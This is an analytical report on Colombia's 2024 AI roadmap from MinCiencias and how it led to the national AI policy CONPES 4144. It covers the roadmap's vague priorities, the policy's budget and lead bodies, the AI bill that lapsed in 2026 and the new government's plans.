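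The ministry proposes using facial recognition, smart cameras and video analysis to improve surveillance of "strategic areas". The proposal appears in the description of the surveillance theme and again in the action plan, but facial recognition is not a numbered route. The ministry doesn't mention authorisation, human review or limits on keeping the images in either place, though its own summary of the Ethical Framework calls for privacy and human control. The risk is well known in the region. Muñoz and colleagues cite a woman in Rio de Janeiro who was jailed after a security camera system mistook her for a fugitive.

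### The action plan

The action plan should have turned this long list into priorities. For ethics, MinCiencias reports that all five themes were rated high-impact and suggests that they "be explored". It then reprints 13 recommendations that already appear in full in an earlier chapter. They come from a 2022 report by the OECD and CAF, the Latin American development bank.

The recommendations are sensible, but they come from an OECD and CAF report written for governments across Latin America, and the ministry didn't adapt them. One is to develop national AI strategies and roadmaps, although this document is already Colombia's roadmap. Three others are to consider points identified in "the present report", which makes no sense outside the original. The ethics list ends with an unrelated item, "automate routine tasks".

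The other lists have similar problems. For education, the ministry gives only the ten additions and doesn't say which of the original 25 routes have priority. For data, it keeps the themes of customised software and supply chains and adds general uses of AI, such as finding new customers. It leaves out ethical data management, the theme closest to the area's objective, which includes privacy by design. For privacy, cybersecurity and defence, the list starts with two problems, "cyberattacks and lack of protocols" and "illegal penetration of AI and adversarial attacks", and the ministry doesn't say what anyone should do about them.

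The ministry does not name a responsible body, a budget or a deadline for any route in the plan. The only dates are for the half-yearly progress reports. The ministry's own method called for a governance scheme alongside the action plan, but the ministry didn't include one.

### Outside assessments and the case for a broad document

Outside assessments mostly cover Colombian AI policy as a whole. Universidad Externado de Colombia credits the roadmap with highlighting the need for effective governance structures to ensure AI is used ethically. The ministry did recognise this need, but it did not say how such structures would work.

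UNDP is more critical, concluding in November 2024 that Colombia's policy documents contained no actions to measure or strengthen AI-specific infrastructure. It didn't single out the roadmap, whose route 31 could count as a partial exception because it would create infrastructure for AI research centres. But this route is one line long and gives no specifications, so it does little to refute the criticism. UNDP also gave Colombia its weakest rating for the public sector's skills in managing and using AI. The ministry proposes ethics education for decision-makers and other groups, but no route specifically for training civil servants to build, buy or run AI systems.

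The main defence of the roadmap is that it was meant to give direction. MinCiencias called it a strategic framework in the launch programme, and the planned CONPES document was to put it into effect. It was reasonable to leave tasks and money to a later policy, because one ministry could not assign them to the rest of the government. A broad text can also be useful when technology is changing quickly. Muñoz and colleagues argue that non-binding guidance is easier to adopt and update than law, and that organisations are less afraid to use AI when they don't risk sanctions.

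This answers the complaint about budgets for other ministries well, but it is less convincing for measures within MinCiencias's own field, such as doctoral scholarships and research centres, because the ministry has directorates for training and for managing research funds. The government could also fund AI measures at the time. Zuluaga Ocampo reports that in early 2024 MinTIC launched a programme for research in AI and aerospace technology with 9.4 billion pesos, about $2.4 million.

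The ministry kept at least 16 of the 26 themes in its action plan and didn't rank them. The need for flexibility doesn't explain these weak priorities, because even a document without a budget can list what the officials who write the next policy should do first.

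## From the roadmap to the national AI policy, CONPES 4144

At the February 2024 launch, the minister, Yesenia Olaya, promised a CONPES document that would reflect the roadmap's actions. MinCiencias planned to prepare it with MinTIC and the DNP and to have it approved in August 2024, when work on the roadmap's actions would begin. The roadmap left open questions such as who would pay and who was responsible, so the answers depended on this second document.

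The council approved CONPES 4144, the National Artificial Intelligence Policy, on 14 February 2025, a year and two days after the roadmap's launch and nearly six months later than planned.

### From draft to approved policy

It is unclear why approval took so long, but the August target looked unrealistic by the start of that month. The CONPES draft of 6 August 2024 was only the second version. Its title page still contained the template's instruction to "click here to enter text", and listed the DNP, MinTIC, MinCiencias and unspecified "other entities". The draft also lacked the final policy's chapters on follow-up, funding and recommendations to the council, so the government probably spent part of the delay working out costs and responsibilities.

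The ministers also changed. The draft lists Olaya at MinCiencias and Mauricio Lizcano at MinTIC, but acting ministers headed both ministries when the council approved the policy. The turnover may have slowed the work, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

The structure hardly changed between the two versions, which share the same six axes and 25 lines of action. The main differences are:

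- Participating bodies: the ministries of defence, labour, trade and education and the Presidency joined the three original bodies on the title page.
- Uses of AI: the diagnosis of missed opportunities grew from about one page to five. It now covers farming, energy, transport, health, justice, tourism, culture and sport, among others.
- Harm to people: the draft covered physical harm from AI systems, and the final policy added mental harm.
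- Privacy: the draft proposed monitoring violations, while the final policy aims to reduce them.
- International participation: this dropped out of the heading of one line of action, although the diagnosis still calls for more of it.

Parts of the approved text still read like a draft. CONPES introduces the action plan as a "preliminary proposal" and gives the policy's period as 2024–2030, although the actions start in 2025. It also schedules one action "between 2025 and 2025".

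### The axes, actions and budget

The policy's general objective is to build the capacity to research, develop, adopt and benefit from AI ethically and sustainably by 2030. The first four of its six axes cover what CONPES calls enablers, the conditions a country needs before it can use AI well. The other two cover risks and adoption.

| Axis | Lines of action | Approximate pages in the action plan | Closest area of the roadmap |
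|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and governance | 3 | 2 | Ethics and governance |
| Data and infrastructure | 5 | 8 | Data and organisations, in part |
| Research, development and innovation | 4 | 1–2 | Education, research and innovation |
| Skills and digital talent | 4 | 3 | Education, research and innovation |
| Risk mitigation | 6 | 5 | Privacy, cybersecurity and defence, in part |
| Use and adoption | 3 | 5 | Innovative and emerging industries |

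Page counts are a crude measure, but research, MinCiencias's own field, takes up strikingly little space, at less than two pages compared with eight for data and infrastructure.

CONPES reports that more than 15 working groups with 150 representatives proposed over 200 actions. The final policy has 106, at a total cost of about 479 billion pesos (roughly $120 million) up to 2030. The average cost per action is about 4.5 billion pesos, or a little over $1 million.

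The budget averages about $20 million a year from 2025 to 2030. CONPES cites an estimate that the Colombian government invested $36.3 million in AI in 2023. The two figures may cover different kinds of spending, but the comparison gives little reason to expect a large increase. CONPES describes the cost as indicative, so the money still had to come from the participating bodies' budgets.

Some figures in the diagnosis are inconsistent. CONPES 4144 states that 1,119 of 5,034 public bodies, or 23.82%, reported using AI, but 1,119 is 22.2% of 5,034. It also states that 6.21% of women and 8.35% of men can use a specialised programming language, and that women are three points below a national average of 9.3%. An average of two groups can't be higher than both of their figures, so the 9.3% must describe a different population. The gap of about two points between women and men is a safer comparison.

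### How the policy uses the roadmap

CONPES cites the roadmap in five sections of the policy's background and diagnosis:

- General background: the roadmap proposes innovation routes for adopting AI ethically and sustainably, and is one of several documents that show the country's progress.
- Ethics: the roadmap shows the need for effective governance structures. CONPES lists what these should involve, including ethical standards, audits, public participation and a national position in international forums.
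- Research: the roadmap records the need to keep promoting AI research and innovation.
- Environment: the roadmap stresses how AI could help with environmental problems.
- Governance: the meetings held around the roadmap are an example of informal coordination, with no legal instrument to define their powers.

Only the passage on ethics goes into any detail. The research passage wrongly describes the roadmap as having five innovation routes, when it has five areas and 130 routes. The environmental passage also notes that Colombia had no initiative to limit AI's own environmental damage, and the roadmap didn't include one either.

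CONPES 4144 makes more use of another MinCiencias project, the regional meetings of 2024, drawing on them in four sections of its diagnosis, usually for evidence. For example, only 17.3% of participants said their institution had any funding for AI projects, and 53.2% saw the lack of programmes for technology transfer and work with companies as a significant barrier. When MinCiencias asked which AI solutions people had used for local problems, the most common answer was that they didn't know of any.

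CONPES 4144 omits the roadmap's 21% baseline for adoption. It cites adoption by 12% of firms in 2020, an average across the subsectors of a survey by the statistics office. It also cites an estimate of 9.7% for large companies, 2.4% for small and medium-sized ones and 0.7% for microenterprises. It places Colombia fifth in the 2023 regional index, while MinCiencias had it sixth. The reason for that difference is unclear.

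### What came from elsewhere

The policy's framework seems to come mainly from the DNP. CONPES 4144 credits the DNP with the diagram of the six axes and cites the European Commission for the idea of enablers, but it doesn't cite the roadmap there. Both the roadmap and the policy cover ethics, research and talent, but most national AI strategies do too, so the overlap alone doesn't prove that one was based on the other.

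Earlier digital policy had a clearer influence on CONPES 4144. CONPES 3975 of 2019 contained 21 actions to prepare the country for AI and related technologies, and it ended in 2022. CONPES presents the new policy as continuing that work. The new policy also builds on the National Digital Strategy for 2023–2026 and on MinTIC's 2022 data infrastructure plan, which had left out the state's computing capacity.

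Internet access is the best example of something the roadmap didn't supply. The policy has a line of action on it, which MinTIC and the National Spectrum Agency are largely responsible for carrying out. By 2027 they are to set rules for using radio frequencies for private networks and for wireless broadband in rural areas. MinTIC is also to let telecoms operators propose covering part of what they owe for using the spectrum with projects that provide or improve internet access. CONPES had good reason to start here, since 36.1% of households had no internet connection, and only 41.4% of those in small settlements and rural areas had one.

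### The two texts compared

| | Roadmap | CONPES 4144 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by | MinCiencias | The national council |
| End date | 2033 | 2030 |
| Proposals | 130 routes | 106 actions |
| Responsible bodies | None named | Lead bodies named |
| Money | No budget | About 479,273 million pesos |
| Deadlines | Only for progress reports | Start and end years for actions |
| Adoption target | 50% of organisations | None in the policy's objectives |
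| Infrastructure | Scattered across areas | One axis, shared with data |

The policy is much easier to carry out than the roadmap, because it lists who should do what and by when. But it ends three years before the roadmap's target date. Even if the government completes all 106 actions, it will need another policy to cover 2031 to 2033.

Following individual proposals from one text to the other gives a more mixed picture.

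**Ethical audits.** MinCiencias had proposed audits of corporate algorithms, a common standard, a national support body and a public register. CONPES agrees that Colombia can't adequately verify whether AI systems follow ethical principles, and one line of action in its ethics axis aims to develop ways to do so. The three actions under that line are guidelines for public bodies, a guide for the private sector and a strategy for involving local governments. None of them sets up audits, an auditing body or a register. The government is also to monitor the ethical impact of the AI policy itself, which is different from auditing companies' algorithms.

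The roadmap's proposal for regulatory sandboxes has a similar problem. CONPES 4144 reports that the data protection authority's sandbox for AI projects operated only until 2022, and none of the ethics actions replaces that sandbox.

Doctoral training is less prominent in the policy than in the roadmap, which had a route for doctoral scholarships at Colombian universities. The policy's lines of action on generating scientific knowledge and strengthening human capital are broad enough to include some funding for doctorates, but no line is specifically about them. The policy's diagnosis covers schools, teachers, undergraduate courses and the labour market, but doesn't discuss a shortage of people with doctorates.

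This omission is surprising given CONPES's own evidence on research. Colombia filed one AI patent application between 2019 and 2023, compared with 305 in Brazil and 86 in Mexico. Over five years it averaged 19.9 AI studies per million inhabitants, below the Latin American average of 25.4. More undergraduate courses alone would not fix this, because universities also need people to supervise and carry out research.

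CONPES 4144 expands the roadmap's proposal on computing infrastructure. The MinCiencias roadmap had offered only two one-line routes and a remark about data centres and the cloud. CONPES 4144 identifies weak computing capacity in the public and private sectors as a problem and devotes a line of action to it. This at least partly addresses the UNDP's complaint of November 2024 that Colombia had no actions for AI-specific infrastructure. Still, the computing line takes up only about a page, compared with roughly three for internet access.

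CONPES 4144 also moves defence from an area of its own to the discussions of research and public security. Its diagnosis lists automated target identification among the main military uses of AI and treats Colombia's lack of capacity as the problem. Like the roadmap, it doesn't discuss what limits the armed forces should observe.

### MinCiencias's tasks and the launch initiatives

CONPES puts MinCiencias and MinTIC jointly in charge of the policy. In the ethics and governance axis, though, the Presidency, the DNP and MinCiencias each lead two of the six actions.

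| Action | Lead body | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Define a governance model and give it a legal basis | Presidency | 2025 |
| Create a national advisory council of AI experts | MinCiencias | 2025 |
| Prepare a strategy for anticipating developments in AI | DNP | 2025 |
| Issue rules, guidelines or codes for national public bodies | Presidency | 2025 |
| Write a guide for companies, universities and private research bodies | MinCiencias | 2025 |
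| Involve local governments in evaluating and updating the policy | DNP | 2028–2030 |

MinCiencias supports the four actions that it doesn't lead. Its own two tasks are to organise advice and to write recommendations, so it has no power over other ministries or companies in this axis. The most important task, deciding how Colombia will govern AI, went to the Presidency.

The advisory council closely resembles the high-level expert committee that MinCiencias was setting up at the time of the launch. CONPES 4144 doesn't list that committee among the existing coordination bodies, which suggests the committee either never started work or had little influence. The council may have been a second attempt at the same idea.

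The other two initiatives from the launch are even harder to trace. MinCiencias planned to start the ColombIA Inteligente programme at the end of February 2024. This may be the AI and aerospace research programme that Zuluaga Ocampo attributes to MinTIC. Colombia had also won a place in a UNESCO and European Commission project on applying AI ethically, but it is unclear what the project achieved there. CONPES 4144 mentions neither initiative in its account of earlier ones, though it relies heavily on UNESCO's ethical recommendations.

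### The AI bill

A CONPES document can direct government bodies, but imposing binding duties on companies generally requires a law. MinCiencias and MinTIC filed a bill on 7 May 2025, less than three months after the council approved the policy.

The outgoing government's bill died as Senate Bill 043 of 2025, joined with House Bill 324, according to Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026). Congress restarts its bill numbering each July, so the low number suggests that the ministries had refiled their May text. The opinion article *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley* (Lozano, 2026) describes a bill that merged more than 13 initiatives. It would have classified AI systems by risk and created an authority to supervise them. This went further than the roadmap, which had proposed only research on how to classify high-risk systems.

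President Gustavo Petro sent Congress a message of urgency, a formal request to handle the bill quickly. Lozano writes that Congress still let the bill lapse on 19 June 2026 without a debate or a vote. CONPES had already counted at least seven AI bills in the 2023–2024 session and saw their different approaches as a sign that the country had no agreed priorities.

The technology industry had asked Congress to shelve the bill, arguing that 91.8% of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and that only 2.4% of those use AI today. CONPES 4144 gives the same 2.4% figure for small and medium-sized companies, citing a 2020 publication. If the industry used the same source, its figure for "today" was about six years old and predated ChatGPT. Low use among small firms is also a weak argument against a risk-based law, because the strictest duties normally apply to high-risk systems, although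 small firms that built or used such systems could still have faced compliance costs.

Supporters had to start again with a new bill because a shelved one can't resume where it stopped. A lawyer at the firm Garrigues told Semana that Bill 025 of 2026 largely repeats the old text, with changes to its principles on local knowledge and free competition. Another lawyer, Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla, expected the new government not to support it in its current form because such regulation could harm the industry. By October, Lozano counted two new bills in Congress and criticised both for ignoring job losses.

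### Carrying out the policy

By late 2026, the deadlines for five of the six ethics and governance actions had passed. There seem to be no published figures on how many of these, or of the 106 actions overall, the government had completed. Because the bill failed, the country also lacked the supervisory authority that could have enforced ethical rules against companies.

Semana's August opinion piece *Colombia tiene documentos sobre IA, lo que no tiene es una política* (2026) argued in its title that Colombia had documents on AI but no policy. This is too strong as a description of CONPES 4144, which has a budget and names who should act. It is harder to dismiss as a judgement on results, because the government has published little evidence of them.

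Abelardo de la Espriella became president that same month, so most of the policy's remaining years fall within his term. In September he met David Vélez, the Colombian founder of the digital bank Nu, and then announced that AI would become "state policy" and that Vélez would be his main unpaid adviser on it, according to Radio Santa Fe's *De La Espriella proyecta convertir a Colombia en el primer país* (2026). He wants to make Colombia the first "AI-native" country in Latin America. It is unclear whether he intends to carry out, revise or replace the existing national AI policy, which runs to 2030.

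His priorities seem different. *David Vélez será asesor ad honorem del Gobierno para impulsar la IA* (Murcia, 2026) reports that one goal of the work with Vélez is a "smaller, efficient and modern" state. CONPES 4144 also promotes AI in public bodies, but it has many other aims, including research, inclusion and protection from harm.

The new government's most concrete step so far is a draft guide to using AI in public procurement. The state purchasing agency, Colombia Compra Eficiente, had prepared the draft by late November, according to El Espectador's *Gobierno busca integrar la IA a la contratación estatal* (2026). The guide fits the policy's axis on use and adoption, though the agency may have written it independently of CONPES 4144.

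Colombia stayed fourth of 20 countries in the region in a 2026 index of AI adoption and gained only one point on the previous year, according to Salazar Gaitán (2026), in *Colombia se mantiene cuarta en adopción de inteligencia artificial en la región*. The index doesn't measure how much of the plan the government has carried out, because companies and the public can adopt AI without any government programme.
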